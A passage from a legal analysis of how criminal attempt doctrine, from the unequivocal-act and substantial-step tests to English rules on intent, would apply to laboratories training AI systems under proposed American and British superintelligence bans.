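The other possibility is a system with no lawful use. Plates for printing counterfeit money, for example, have almost no other use. A narrow AI system could come close. If a company trained a model only to disable the control systems of British police forces, and no police force had hired it to test them, jurors would struggle to think of an innocent reason. That might be enough under the British draft, which defines superintelligence by the ability to defeat such institutions. Under the American definition, a superintelligent system exceeds humans in most domains or tasks, so it would also be useful for medicine,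 accounting and thousands of other lawful purposes.

### What a threshold changes

A threshold offence removes most of this difficulty, because the film only has to show that the managers mean to exceed a fixed number of operations.

The job's settings show that. A common rule of thumb for the number of operations in a training run is six times the number of adjustable values the model uses for each piece of text, times the number of pieces of text. If the engineers load 83 trillion pieces of text and a model that uses 2 trillion such values for each piece, the run will take about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the American limit. A defence lawyer could still suggest that they were testing the hardware and meant to cancel the job after ten hours. That is possible, as the innocent explanation for the pipe was, but the jury could reject it if the engineers had scheduled 58 days on the cluster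 and arranged for staff to watch the run throughout.

The earlier stages remain ambiguous even with a threshold. The chips could train many small models or serve customers. The largest scaling experiment uses 2×10^24 operations, and the laboratory might have run it to plan a lawful model of 9×10^24. Under the strict test, the attempt would therefore begin when the engineers load or launch the main run, at most a day or so before they complete the offence.

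Salmond's rule creates an odder problem for an activity offence like the one in the British draft, where the completed offence depends on what the activities are "designed" to do. Because the rule applies only to attempts, a prosecutor could use the managers' private messages to prove the completed offence but not an attempt at it.

### Letting in what the company says

The looser version of the test considers the person's statements of purpose when asking whether the act is unequivocal. In its 2010 report, the Law Reform Commission compares the two versions using the example of a man who admitted he wanted to steal a car after witnesses saw him trying to force its door at night. On the strict version, he has not attempted theft because, judging by his actions alone, he might have wanted to borrow the car or sleep in it. On the looser version, his admission removes the doubt, and the Commission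 thinks this is the common-sense view.

The looser version gives a sensible result for the car. But if a confession can resolve any ambiguity, the man who buys matches and confesses has also acted unequivocally. So has the laboratory that orders chips and explains in a memo to its board that they are for building superintelligence. A court could use the looser version to establish what the managers wanted, but would need another test to separate preparation from attempt. The Commission concluded that where courts had adopted the unequivocal-act approach, it had inevitably become a test of nearness.

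The choice between the strict and looser versions of the test would also affect what companies say publicly about their aims. Under the looser version, a laboratory that announces it is building superintelligence takes on more legal risk than one that calls the same work a coding assistant, so its lawyers would presumably advise against the announcement. The announcement adds no legal risk under the strict version.

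A court could avoid some of these problems by counting words that help to carry out the plan and ignoring words that only describe it, as Salmond seems to have done with Barker's letter. The command that starts the main run, the false report to the regulator and the instructions for post-training would count, but an interview or a message to a friend would not. A pitch to investors is harder to classify, because the managers would be using it both to describe their plan and to raise money for it.

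## The Model Penal Code's substantial-step test

Under the Model Penal Code, jurors may consider a confession, an email or a pitch to investors, but they cannot convict someone of attempt on words alone. Section 5.01(1)(c), reproduced in Open Casebook's *MPC 5.01 Criminal Attempt*, requires an act or omission that is "a substantial step in a course of conduct planned to culminate in" the crime. Under Section 5.01(2), the step must also be "strongly corroborative of the actor's criminal purpose".

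To corroborate something is to confirm it when there is already other evidence for it. If Salmond's man has told a friend about the haystack, buying matches confirms it only a little. Ray's safe-cracking tool confirms much more strongly what he told his friend about the coin shop. Neither man's conduct has to prove his purpose by itself, as it would have to under the strict unequivocality test.

### The drafters' reasons

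The Second Circuit's *United States v. Jackson* (1977), an appeal over a planned bank robbery in Brooklyn, quotes the drafters' explanation at length. The drafters wanted the crime of attempt to cover acts earlier than the last one, but not every act done with criminal intent. Because their test depends on what the accused has already done, he can be guilty even if "further major steps" remain.

The Code's drafters also dropped any inquiry into whether the defendant would probably have stopped. They expected the substantial step to show that his purpose was firm and to spare people who had taken only remote preparatory steps. They expected the corroboration requirement to address the difficulty of proving that purpose.

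The Fifth Circuit changed the Model Penal Code's wording slightly in *United States v. Mandujano* (1974), which other federal courts have followed. It required conduct "strongly corroborative of the firmness of the defendant's criminal intent", and noted that its language was close to that of a proposed federal criminal code, which Congress never enacted.

The difference hardly matters for bank robbers. Someone sitting outside a bank with a loaded shotgun and a mask confirms both what he wants and that he is serious. But a company that spends billions of dollars on chips confirms only that it is serious about something. If its emails already establish that the managers want superintelligence, a court that follows *Mandujano* could treat the spending as strong evidence that they mean it. Under the Code's own wording, the defence could reply that the spending doesn't confirm that they want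 superintelligence rather than a better coding assistant.

An ordinary act does little to confirm a laboratory's purpose, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that 10 of 100 laboratories want superintelligence and the other 90 want only better products. All 10 buy a large cluster, and so do 81 of the 90. Learning that a laboratory bought one raises the chance that it wants superintelligence from 10% to about 11% (10 out of 91). Suppose also that 8 of the 10, but only 9 of the 90, spend most of post-training teaching a model to do AI research without help. Learning that a laboratory did this raises the chance from 10% to 47% (8 out of 17). Courts don't calculate corroboration this way, but it is hard to see how an act that nearly every innocent company performs could be strongly corroborative.

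### How far is far enough

In March 1973 an undercover officer in a San Antonio bar asked Roy Mandujano for an ounce of heroin. Mandujano took $650 in advance, drove off to find a supplier, and returned the money about an hour later because he couldn't find the man. A jury convicted him of attempting to distribute heroin, and the judge sentenced him to 15 years. The Fifth Circuit upheld the conviction. Taking the money could be a substantial step, and the prosecution did not have to prove that the supplier existed.

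Rizzo, by contrast, won his appeal in New York because he was still looking for the man he meant to rob. If Mandujano could attempt to distribute heroin he had not located, a laboratory could presumably attempt to build superintelligence before it had worked out the whole method.

The robbers in *Jackson* got closer. On Monday 14 June 1976 they drove to the bank with a sawed-off shotgun, masks and handcuffs, but arrived too late to catch the manager opening up. They recruited another man and returned. One of them went in to look for cameras, and another covered the car's licence plate with a false one. Then they decided the bank was too busy and postponed the robbery for a week. By the next Monday an accomplice had told the FBI. The others drove around near the bank and parked for a while. They sped off when they noticed the agents, who arrested them.

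The Second Circuit upheld convictions for two attempted robberies, one for each Monday, although nobody had threatened anyone. The judges said the men had reaffirmed their purpose by postponing the robbery. On that reasoning, managers who scrap a disappointing main run and schedule another could face two counts of attempt. The judges also warned prosecutors not to split a single crime into parts and punish each one, so the laboratory's twenty scaling experiments would presumably not count as twenty attempts.

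The Eighth Circuit adopted the substantial-step test in *United States v. Joyce* (1982) but reversed Michael Joyce's conviction. In October 1980, Joyce flew from Oklahoma City to St. Louis with $22,000 to buy cocaine from an undercover police officer. The officer handed him a wrapped package but would not open it until he saw the money. Joyce would not show the money until he saw the cocaine, and he left without buying anything. The court reversed because he still had to produce the money and take possession of the drug.

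The decision in *Joyce* looks wrong on the drafters' account, since the judges measured what Joyce had left to do and gave little weight to his having flown to another city with the full price in his luggage. It is also hard to reconcile with *Acosta*, where the defendant had likewise turned down cocaine but lost under New York's dangerous-proximity test, which is supposed to be more favorable to defendants. The name of the test evidently did not decide either case. Managers who ran the scaling experiments and then refused to fund the main run would certainly cite *Joyce*.

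In *United States v. Gladish* (2008), the Seventh Circuit had to decide whether talk could be a substantial step. Brian Gladish, 35, had proposed sex in an internet chat room to a government agent posing as a 14-year-old girl. He discussed travelling to meet her but arranged nothing. Judge Richard Posner ordered an acquittal on the charge of attempted enticement because "hot air is all the record shows". If such talk were enough, he wrote, anyone who said he planned to rob a bank would already have attempted to rob it. A hotel reservation or a nonrefundable bus ticket might have counted as a substantial step.

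A chief executive who only announces that the company will build superintelligence is in Gladish's position. A nonrefundable order for 200,000 chips is more like the bus ticket, because it commits the buyer to some extent. But the order is less specific than a ticket to one destination, because a laboratory can use the chips for almost any model.

Posner also read the test in a way that the drafters had avoided, requiring the accused to do something that makes it "reasonably clear" that he would have completed the crime if nobody had interrupted him and he had made no mistake. The judges in Joyce likewise required an act that would lead to the crime in the ordinary course of things. These readings bring back much of the probable desistance test. They would also help a laboratory whose own staff doubted that the programme could produce superintelligence, at least if the court did not treat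 a failed method as a mere mistake.

### The Code's examples

Section 5.01(2) lists seven kinds of conduct that a judge may not rule insufficient as a matter of law if the conduct strongly corroborates the defendant's criminal purpose. The jury may still acquit. Three of the examples (following a victim, luring a victim, and entering a building unlawfully) have no obvious counterpart in AI development, but the other four might.

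One of the Code's examples of conduct that can be a substantial step is reconnoitring the place where the accused plans to commit the crime. Whether scaling experiments fit that description is probably the hardest question about the whole programme under this test.

Another example is possessing materials that are specially designed for the crime or that "can serve no lawful purpose of the actor under the circumstances". A related example covers possessing, collecting or making materials at or near the scene, if doing so serves no lawful purpose. The laboratory's chips are already in the building where it would train the model, so the argument would be about whether they serve a lawful purpose.

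The words "of the actor under the circumstances" make these examples broader than they first appear. Handcuffs and toy revolvers are lawful, but the judges in *Jackson* decided they had no lawful purpose in a suitcase with shotguns outside a bank. So the laboratory cannot win just by showing that thousands of companies buy the same chips. It would have to show a lawful use of its own, such as serving an existing product to customers or training a smaller model.

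Most laboratories could show that easily. A company might be unable to if it had no customers and no other projects, and had leased the chips only until the last day of post-training. Even then, if the law banned only a finished superintelligent system, the company's lawyers could argue that the chips also served to build a slightly weaker system, which would be lawful and valuable.

Software might be easier to classify than hardware. Suppose the engineers write a program that rewards the model only for designing and running AI experiments without human approval. The American bill would forbid systems able to automate AI research, and under such a law a prosecutor could call the program specially designed for the crime.

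The remaining example is asking an innocent agent to do something that is an element of the crime. Suppose a manager tells an engineer to launch a training run of 10^27 operations, and the engineer wrongly believes that the company has a government charter for it. Under the American pause, training past the limit is the forbidden conduct, so the instruction alone could be a substantial step. New York's highest court treated the prisoner's notes in *Lendof-Gonzalez* as mere planning, and it might well treat the manager's instruction as only preparation.

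### Chemicals for a drug laboratory

The federal cases with the closest facts involve people who gathered what they needed to make an illegal drug. In *United States v. Noreikis* (1973), which the Fifth Circuit summarises in its *Mandujano* opinion, the defendants had the chemicals needed to synthesise DMT, a hallucinogen. The Seventh Circuit held that their preparations had already become an attempt to manufacture it. But the court refused to set a general rule about equipment, saying that obtaining the instrument of a crime might be preparation in one situation and not in another.

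A prosecutor would say that the laboratory has done the same as the defendant in the DMT case. It has the chips, electricity and text, and only has to combine them by a process its staff know well. The prosecutor would add that this can be an attempt even though the product does not exist yet, because the DMT had not been made either.

The comparison fails because chips and text have an enormous lawful market even in combination. Each chemical in a case like *Noreikis* may have lawful uses, but someone who collects the whole set, with no other work that needs them, probably chose them to make the drug. Every developer of language models needs both chips and text, so having both is evidence that someone plans to build an AI model, but not of how capable the model will be.

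The laboratory is more like a brewer in a country that bans beer stronger than 5%. The brewer needs barley, hops and yeast for both legal and illegal beer, so a delivery of barley does not help a jury decide which he intends to make. The recipe would help, and the quantities might too. Unlike the brewer, who knows roughly how strong his beer will be, the laboratory's managers may not know whether their training recipe will produce superintelligence.

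The analogy works better for a threshold offence. If the law bans training runs above 10^25 operations, a schedule for a run of 10^27 corresponds to the recipe. But 200,000 chips can also do a great deal of lawful computation, and the schedule alone does not make buying them equivalent to the first stage of cooking.

### Are scaling experiments reconnaissance?

A prosecutor would argue that a laboratory runs scaling experiments for the same reason that robbers visit a bank beforehand, which is to find out what could go wrong before they commit themselves. The laboratory uses the results to choose the settings of the main run, much as the robbers in *Jackson* went in to find the cameras. An experiment need not fit the words "reconnoitering the place" exactly, because the Code's list is not exhaustive. The engineers also do more than look, since they train real models with the methods they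 intend to use later.

The prosecutor also does not have to show that only a criminal would run these experiments. Under *United States v. Manley* (1980), as quoted in Alexi's *What constitutes a substantial step towards an attempted murder?*, a substantial step "need not be incompatible with innocence", but it must be necessary to completing the crime. Douglas, the Anthropic researcher, considers such experiments essential before a costly pretraining run.

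A plan to go ahead with a main run if the experiments go well is still a plan. The robbers in *Jackson* looked through the bank's window, decided to get another man, looked again and postponed the robbery, and the judges still found an attempt that day. This weakens an argument the defence could begin with, that the managers ran the experiments to find out whether a main run was worthwhile and so had no settled course of conduct "planned to culminate" in a crime.

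The better defence is that scaling experiments are ordinary research. Law-abiding developers run small training jobs all the time, and they would run many of the same ones to plan a lawful model, whereas law-abiding people do not drive to banks with shotguns to check the cameras. Results about how a model's errors fall as it grows are useful for nearly any language model. Ray's first visit to the coin shop was also ordinary, and the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission thought it was probably enough, but he went to check on the one safe he meant to rob. An experiment that would help with any large model has no such connection to a particular crime.

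That suggests looking at each experiment's purpose. If the staff wanted to know which data mixture gives lower error, the experiment is research, even if a manager hopes for superintelligence one day. The experiment is fairly close to reconnaissance if the staff wanted to know whether a method would make a particular main run produce an AI researcher better than any human, and the managers had already agreed to launch that run if it would. A court could reasonably find an attempt at the result offence in that case, though it would need strong separate evidence of the plan.

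With a threshold offence, the sizes of the experiments help the prosecution. Suppose the managers claim that the experiments were preparation for a lawful model of 9×10^24 operations. The largest experiment used 2×10^24, or 22% of that model's computation, and all twenty together used 10^25, more than the model itself. Few companies would use more computation to plan a run than to carry it out. For the main run of 10^27, the same experiments amount to a sensible 1%. The managers could answer, perhaps truthfully, that they planned to build several lawful models from the same results. But the sizes of the experiments still corroborate the schedule, while their mere existence does not.

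### The six stages

The table assumes that the prosecution has good evidence of purpose from emails or minutes, and that the court applies the test roughly as federal courts do. It uses the American bill's threshold of 10^25 operations.

| Stage | Attempt at the result offence? | Attempt at the threshold offence? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chips and data | Probably not | Probably not, unless the laboratory has no lawful use for them |
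| 2. Scaling experiments | Arguable if they serve a settled plan for this system | Probably, by the end of the stage |
| 3. Launch of the main run | Probably | Yes, until the run passes the limit after about 14 hours |
| 4. Checkpoint decisions | Yes, if the managers choose to continue | Already completed |
| 5. Post-training | Yes | Already completed |
| 6. Finished system | Yes, if it falls short of superintelligence | Already completed |

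At stage 1, a court that stressed firmness or the seriousness of the crime could go further than the table suggests, especially if the order was enormous and the managers could not cancel it. But merely asking suppliers for a quote would surely not be enough. *Joyce* discusses a case in which another federal appeals court held that a preliminary discussion about the price of dynamite was not an attempt to receive explosives.

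The launch differs because it commits the whole cluster for 58 days. In the smuggling case *Gregg v. United States* (1940), described in the *Mandujano* opinion, a man had loaded liquor into his car to take it to Kansas. The Eighth Circuit held that he was attempting to transport it there from the moment he began the journey, because transporting goods is a continuing act and does not happen only at the border. A run that will pass 10^25 operations after 14 hours is similarly under way toward that threshold from launch. For the result offence, the outcome is less certain because the main run might produce a lawful system, so proving an attempt depends more on the evidence of purpose.

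A court might place the threshold for an attempt shortly before the training run launches. The Sixth Circuit upheld the conviction of a man named Alebbini for attempting to provide material support to the Islamic State. He had bought tickets to Turkey, collected his boarding pass at the Cincinnati airport and headed towards security. By that standard, engineers who have loaded the training job and are waiting for its start time have taken a substantial step.

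If the managers stop at stage 4, the federal courts would not accept that as a defence. The Code's renunciation defence might protect them if they stopped because a checkpoint frightened them and they gave up trying to build superintelligence altogether, but probably not if they stopped because a checkpoint was disappointing. If Congress wants laboratories to stop when they see warning signs, it should include this defence in the statute.

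At stage 5, the choice of training tasks can corroborate purpose where the chips did not. Even without that corroboration, starting the last round of training may be enough under section 5.01(1)(b). If the finished system at stage 6 falls short of superintelligence, the only issue left to dispute is purpose.

### Vagueness and the weight of intention

The word "substantial" has no precise measure. Marquette University Law School's *Seventh Circuit Week in Review, Part II* (2008) calls the standard "rather vague" and observes that courts have struggled to say how far a person must go toward committing a crime to meet it. A laboratory that wants to obey the law would have trouble telling its engineers where to stop.

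Defenders of the Code answer that its examples give the word "substantial" some content. Professor Robbins, quoted in Open Casebook's *Inchoate Offenses*, treats the Code as a middle ground because it combines an abstract term with a list. This answer works well for burglary but less well for AI, because the drafters chose examples from crimes with victims, buildings and tools. Congress could address that by writing its own list for a superintelligence ban. The list could include loading a training job that would exceed the limit and expressly exclude ordinary purchases of chips.

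The older tests are no clearer. "Dangerously near" doesn't specify a measurable distance either, and Judge Learned Hand, reviewing the cases in 1950, wrote that "there is, and obviously can be, no definite line".

The more serious complaint is that strong evidence of purpose can make up for weak evidence of conduct. *Objectivist vs. Subjectivist Views of Criminality* (Robinson and Darley, 1998) gives the example of someone who asks a secretary to type a letter, the first of several steps in an elaborate fraud. The request would not have been an attempt at common law but could be a substantial step under modern codes. The Fifth Circuit relied partly on an 1832 US Supreme Court decision about attempting to fit out and arm a ship for a foreign power. Ships, like computing clusters, have many innocent uses, and the Court said that the offence "consists principally in the intention with which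 the preparations were made".

Defenders of the test reply that intention matters because it makes people dangerous, and that requiring a substantial step keeps the law from punishing intention alone. *Gladish* and *Joyce* support them. In *Joyce*, the judges assumed that the defendant had come to buy cocaine and still reversed the conviction. The drafters' requirement that the step corroborate the criminal purpose is also a safeguard, as long as courts apply it to the purpose itself. If courts ask only whether the managers were serious, a careless email about superintelligence could make buying a large cluster a crime.

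### What jurors do with the tests

Lawyers generally assume that prosecutors do better under the substantial-step test than under the proximity test. Sood, in *Attempted Justice* (2019), tested that assumption in three experiments on people without legal training. In the first, participants applied one of the two tests to a case whose facts suggested innocence, suggested guilt or were ambiguous. The second used real jury instructions and varied the crime, which was attempted terrorism, arson or trespass. The third varied the defendant's implied religion (Muslim, Christian or neither).

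The choice of test did change the verdicts, but participants were harsher on defendants under the proximity test, the opposite of what legislators intended. Sood suggests that the language of nearness may have made participants see the defendant as already close to the crime, and may also evoke a sense of threat. The proximity test also appeared more open to bias, both for and against defendants, depending on the crime and the defendant's implied religion.

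If jurors in a superintelligence case behaved the same way, a legislature that chose the substantial-step test to convict earlier could get fewer convictions. The phrase "dangerously near" might especially alarm jurors when it refers to superintelligence. But Sood leaves the effects of group deliberation to future research, and a jury that spends weeks hearing about training runs may behave differently from people judging a short case.

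Judges also limit what jurors can do. Juries convicted Rizzo under New York's proximity test and Joyce and Gladish in federal court, but appeals courts reversed all three convictions. The wording of the test may therefore matter more to appeals judges than to jurors.

Sood proposes, among other reforms, asking jurors specific questions along with the verdict. The trial judge in *Mandujano* did something similar after the jury had convicted, asking which acts it had found proved. The jurors did not find that Mandujano had made the alleged phone calls to locate heroin, but they agreed that he had taken the $650 and that this was an act in furtherance of the crime. In a laboratory's trial, a judge could ask separately about the chips, the experiments and the launch. An appeal court would then know which of them the jury had treated as the substantial step.

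Robinson and Darley, whose earlier work supplied the story of Ray the locksmith, asked ordinary people to judge short scenarios. Participants broadly agreed with modern codes that conduct doesn't deserve punishment until a person acts on a firm intention. But they preferred the common law's approach to setting the amount of punishment, which gives more weight to the harm that occurs.

Like federal law, the Code mostly grades attempts as severely as completed crimes, though the Code grades attempts at the gravest felonies less severely. Jurors might therefore accept that the managers committed a crime by launching the main run, yet think it unjust for them to face the same 20 years as managers who actually built a superintelligent system.

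## Whether developers intend superintelligence

In the early 1920s John Thacker and two friends got drunk at a church festival in Virginia and set off down the county road. They passed a tent where Mrs J. A. Ratrie was camping with her children and had left a lamp burning by her bed. Thacker said he was going to shoot the light out and fired three times. One bullet went through the head of the bed and just missed her and the baby sleeping beside her. A jury convicted him of attempted murder.

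In *Thacker v. Commonwealth* (1922), the Supreme Court of Virginia overturned a conviction for attempted murder because Thacker had been aiming at a lamp, not at the woman he was accused of trying to kill. If the bullet had killed her, he might have been guilty of murder, which does not always require intent to kill, but attempted murder does. The court applied the same rule in 2007 when it reversed the conviction of a defendant named Baldwin because the evidence did not show that he had meant to kill with his vehicle.

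Thacker had done the last thing he was going to do and had come within inches of killing someone, but he was not trying to kill anyone. His prosecution would therefore have failed under any test for how far an act must go to count as an attempt. Similarly, a laboratory could carelessly come within a day of building superintelligence without having attempted to build it.

### Taking a risk is not enough

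English law has the same rule. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Inchoate offences*, a person can commit criminal damage recklessly but can attempt it only if they intend the damage.

Suppose the example laboratory's managers want a better coding assistant and go ahead with training even though their staff warn them of a one-in-five chance that the finished system will be superintelligent. If it is superintelligent, they may have committed the reckless form of a result offence, which the American bill's criminal penalties would cover. If it falls short, or if the police stop the run at the ninth checkpoint, they have not attempted that offence. The police therefore could not use the law of attempt to stop them before they built superintelligence.

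Legislatures usually deal with this problem by making the risky conduct itself a crime. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has not attempted to kill, but has still committed a driving offence. A limit on operations and the recklessness version of clause 7 in the British draft work the same way.

The rule can also seem to single out the less dangerous developer. Suppose a laboratory is trying to build superintelligence by a method its staff give a 5% chance of working. A competitor only wants a product to sell, but its staff think there is a 60% chance that their work will produce superintelligence. Only the laboratory can be guilty of an attempt, although by these estimates the competitor is twelve times as likely to build the system. The laboratory's low odds are no defence under the definition of intention quoted in the Law Commission's *Conspiracy and Attempts* (2009),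 which English judges gave as a decision to bring something about so far as that lies within the accused's power.

One justification for considering intent is that people who want a result keep trying. A laboratory that wants superintelligence will look for a better method if its current one fails, while a competitor that wants a commercial product will be satisfied once the product sells. This reasoning makes sense for burglary, but it is less convincing when a single success could be catastrophic, because the chance that the current training run produces superintelligence may then matter more than what the developer would do next.

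### When the result is almost certain

A high probability of a result can substitute for the purpose of causing it only when the probability approaches certainty. Under the Model Penal Code provision in Open Casebook, believing that the result will follow is enough for an attempt only if the person thinks he has nothing left to do, like the man who put a bomb on an aircraft to collect insurance. Someone who has only taken a substantial step must still have the purpose of causing the result.

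English law does not divide the cases this way. The Law Commission gives the example of a man who wants to destroy only property with a bomb but realises, just as he decides to detonate it, that a passer-by is almost certain to die. A jury may infer that he intended the death. If the passer-by survives, the man could be guilty of attempted murder.

Suppose the managers want only a coding assistant but are virtually certain that their programme will produce superintelligence. An English jury could convict them at the launch of the main run if it thought the launch went beyond preparation. Under the Code, they probably could not be convicted until they started post-training 58 days later, or even until its final round. Believing that superintelligence was 60% likely would not be enough to convict them under either system.

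### Suspicion about an existing fact

English courts have disagreed about whether someone can be guilty of an attempt if he was only reckless about a circumstance, meaning a fact that must exist when he acts. In *R v Khan* (1990), an attempted rape case, the Court of Appeal held that the accused had to intend the physical act, but that recklessness about the victim's consent was enough, as it then was for rape itself. Herring (2020), in *Criminal Law*, explains that this is controversial because it might allow a court to convict someone of attempted dangerous driving for reversing out of his drive in a car that, unknown to him, was in a dangerous condition.

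The Court of Appeal took a stricter view in *R v Pace and Rogers* (2014). Undercover police officers had sold metal to a scrapyard and hinted that it was stolen, telling Rogers, the owner, that one plaque was "a bit naughty". None of it was stolen, according to Comsure, a compliance firm. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict Rogers and his employee Pace of attempting to convert criminal property if the two men had suspected that the metal was stolen. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions because the men had to know that the property was criminal, not just suspect it, according to WLR Daily's *Regina v Pace and another* (2014).

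*Pace and Rogers and the Mens Rea of Criminal Attempt* (Child and Hunt, 2014) welcomes the decision as a return to first principles and argues that the courts should overrule *Khan*. But the CPS guidance still follows *Khan*'s approach, so the point remains open.

The disagreement would not affect most superintelligence prosecutions, because a system that does not exist yet is a consequence of the training, and on either view the accused must intend the consequences. It could matter at stage 6, because ControlAI's draft is meant to prohibit operating a superintelligent system as well as developing one. If Parliament allowed recklessness for the operating offence, and police stopped staff just before they switched on a system they only suspected was superintelligent, the prosecutor would cite *Khan* and the defence would cite *Pace*.

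Parliament might also use the *Khan* approach to reach reckless developers earlier. The CPS describes a case of attempted aggravated arson in which the prosecution had to prove an intention to cause damage by fire but only recklessness about endangering life. Parliament could create a similar offence of intentionally training a model using more than 10^25 operations while reckless about whether it would be superintelligent. To prove an attempt, a prosecutor would then need to show purpose only for the size of the run. *Pace* makes it less certain that the courts would accept this reading.

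### What the companies say they are building

Critics of the AI companies tend to think the companies obviously intend to build superintelligence. Connor Leahy, an AI researcher who campaigns against superintelligence, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the companies' research departments advertise it as their primary goal. "They go to parties and brag about building superintelligence," he said, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Lord Clement-Jones, a British peer, called superintelligence the explicit goal of major AI companies in a debate that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

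Several companies have publicly described superintelligence as a goal. When Safe Superintelligence launched in June 2024, its founders announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was beginning to aim beyond human-level AI to superintelligence, and in June that it was a superintelligence research company "before anything else". In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg described Meta's vision as bringing "personal superintelligence to everyone".

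Companies do not necessarily use "superintelligence" in the sense a statute would. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman announced a superintelligence team at Microsoft and said it would pursue "humanist superintelligence", which would work within limits and tend towards particular domains such as medicine. A system that diagnosed patients better than any doctor but did nothing else would not meet the American bill's definition, which requires exceeding human performance in most domains.

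Anthropic and Google DeepMind have generally preferred terms other than "superintelligence". In an October 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described "powerful AI" that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. Such a system would probably meet the American definition. In April 2025, Google DeepMind wrote about artificial general intelligence at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. A system that only matched humans might have met Sanders and Casar's early wording, but not the text they introduced.

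Amodei's essay is mainly about what powerful AI could do for the world, so it is weaker evidence of a goal than Altman's posts. Anthropic also argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. That is a reason for building it, and people can intend to do something even if they regret it or think circumstances have forced them to do it.

Alex Sobel, who introduced the British bill, wrote in PoliticsHome that companies are "recklessly racing to develop superintelligence". In criminal law, only the accusation of racing would help to prove an attempt, because it implies that superintelligence is the companies' aim, while recklessness describes their attitude to the danger.

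All of these company statements are from 2024 and 2025, before either bill existed. If a ban took effect, companies would presumably change what they said, and some would change what they wanted. A prosecutor would therefore need evidence from closer to the time of the training run.

### A declared goal and a product to sell

A company that names superintelligence as its goal, and is training the system it hopes will achieve it, has little room to deny intent. Its lawyers could argue that the announcements were marketing. Executives do exaggerate to attract investors and staff, and casual boasts are weak evidence. But a chief executive who told a jury that he had never meant what he told investors would risk a fraud case.

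Purpose is harder to prove against a company that wants the most capable model it can sell. "As capable as possible" has no upper limit, so a prosecutor could argue that it includes superintelligence. A driver who wants to go as fast as his car can intends to break a 70 mph limit if he knows the car can reach 120, but not if he thinks it can only reach 65. The company's managers, however, may not know how capable their system can become.

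One way to tell whether developers intend superintelligence is to ask whether they would think they had failed if the system fell just short. Suppose again that a superintelligent system must beat experts at 51 of 100 kinds of work. A company that wants a good product would be almost as happy with 50 as with 51. Unless it is virtually certain that the system will reach 51, the company has at most risked building superintelligence. But if its business plan needs a system that can replace experts at 60 kinds of work, superintelligence is its means of making money. People intend the means they choose, so the company intends to build superintelligence, just as a robber who only wants to pay his rent still intends to rob.

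### Going ahead only if it is safe

In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes past promises by Meta to "stop development", by OpenAI to "halt further development" and by Anthropic to pause if its technology outpaced its safeguards. The sponsors say none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to act on its promise. But a laboratory's managers might sincerely mean to finish a superintelligent system only if they can make it safe, and they could then say that they do not yet intend to build it.

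Conditions like this usually don't help the accused. In *Saik*, a conspiracy case quoted by the Law Commission, Lord Nicholls said that people who plan to rob a bank if the coast is clear have still conspired to rob it. The law of attempt is a little less settled. In *Husseyn* (1977), the accused had tampered with the door of a van containing a bag, and the Court of Appeal held that someone who would steal only if he found something worth stealing had no present intention to steal. Later judges avoided this result by having prosecutors word the charge differently. The Law Commission recommended amending the 1981 Act so that a conditional intention would be enough for attempt, but Parliament has not done so.

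Some conditions do remove the criminal purpose. Crimeline's *Sadeer* (2018) reports that the Court of Appeal quashed an attempted rape conviction, partly because the evidence did not show that the accused meant to go on regardless of consent. Someone who will act only with consent does not intend to commit rape. Similarly, under the American pause, a laboratory that would launch its run only if the government granted it a charter would intend to do only what the law allowed. But managers who will finish a system if they themselves judge it safe intend something that a ban on superintelligence would still forbid.

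The managers have a better argument under the Model Penal Code. Under section 2.02(6), a conditional purpose counts unless the condition removes the harm the law is meant to prevent. If that harm is loss of control, a system the managers had proved they could control would not cause it. To show that loss of control is the harm, their lawyers could quote Sanders, who described superintelligence as operating "beyond our control" in a post reported by Axios, and Sobel, who argues that nobody could control a system built with anything like today's methods.

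A court would probably reject this defence, because Sanders and Casar propose a permanent ban and do not let developers decide when a system is safe. The defence would be stronger if the statute let a regulator approve a superintelligent system that had passed a safety review.

### An ambition for a later run

Suppose a company's website says that it is building superintelligence, but it has designed its present run to produce a model that beats experts at 40 kinds of work. The managers hope that the next run, a year later and ten times as large, will produce one that beats experts at 55. They have the purpose of building superintelligence, but they expect to achieve it with a run that has not begun. Similarly, a man who trains as a locksmith because he intends to rob a coin shop one day has the purpose of stealing throughout his apprenticeship, but nobody would call the apprenticeship attempted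 theft.

A prosecutor could reply that, under the Code, both runs belong to one course of conduct planned to end in superintelligence. But at a company whose only goal is superintelligence, hiring a receptionist would also be part of that course of conduct. The Code requires the step to strongly corroborate the criminal purpose. Hiring a receptionist does not, and the present run may not either if the company would have trained the same model for its customers anyway.

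The prosecutor's argument is stronger if the managers intend the present model to design and run its successor's training. Training the present model is then more like making a safe-cracking tool than learning to be a locksmith. An English court might still consider this mere preparation, not an attempt, because the training run that would produce the superintelligent system has not started.

A developer's general ambition to build superintelligence therefore does not by itself establish that a particular training run had that purpose. It does make other evidence easier to believe, such as an engineer's testimony that managers expected this model to be superintelligent. The distinction between a general ambition and the purpose of a particular run would matter much less under clause 7 of the British draft, because a developer can commit the full offence by training one model in order to facilitate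 the development of another.

### Evidence from inside the company

The judges in *Thacker* said that prosecutors could prove intent by direct or circumstantial evidence. The best evidence against a laboratory would probably be the documents its managers read and approved shortly before the training run began. A run that occupies 200,000 chips for 58 days is expensive, so someone presumably had to explain what the company would gain from it.

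| Evidence | Suggests that this run aims at superintelligence | Suggests that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Capability target | Beat experts at 55 kinds of work | Beat them at 40, and go further next year |
| Business plan | Profits depend on passing 51 | Profits are about the same just below 51 |
| Rule for checkpoints | Continue as the forecast for the finished system approaches 51 | Stop the run if the forecast reaches 45 |
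| Post-training plan | Keep adding tasks until the model passes 51 | Finish when the product works |

A rule for stopping is good evidence of what the managers intend only if they follow it. If they set a limit of 45 and raise it each time the forecast gets close, it starts to look as if they wrote the limit to persuade a jury.

The evidence must also concern the person whose purpose is in question. An engineer who launches a training run because it is her job, and who thinks talk of superintelligence is nonsense, does not have the purpose of building it, even if the chief executive does.

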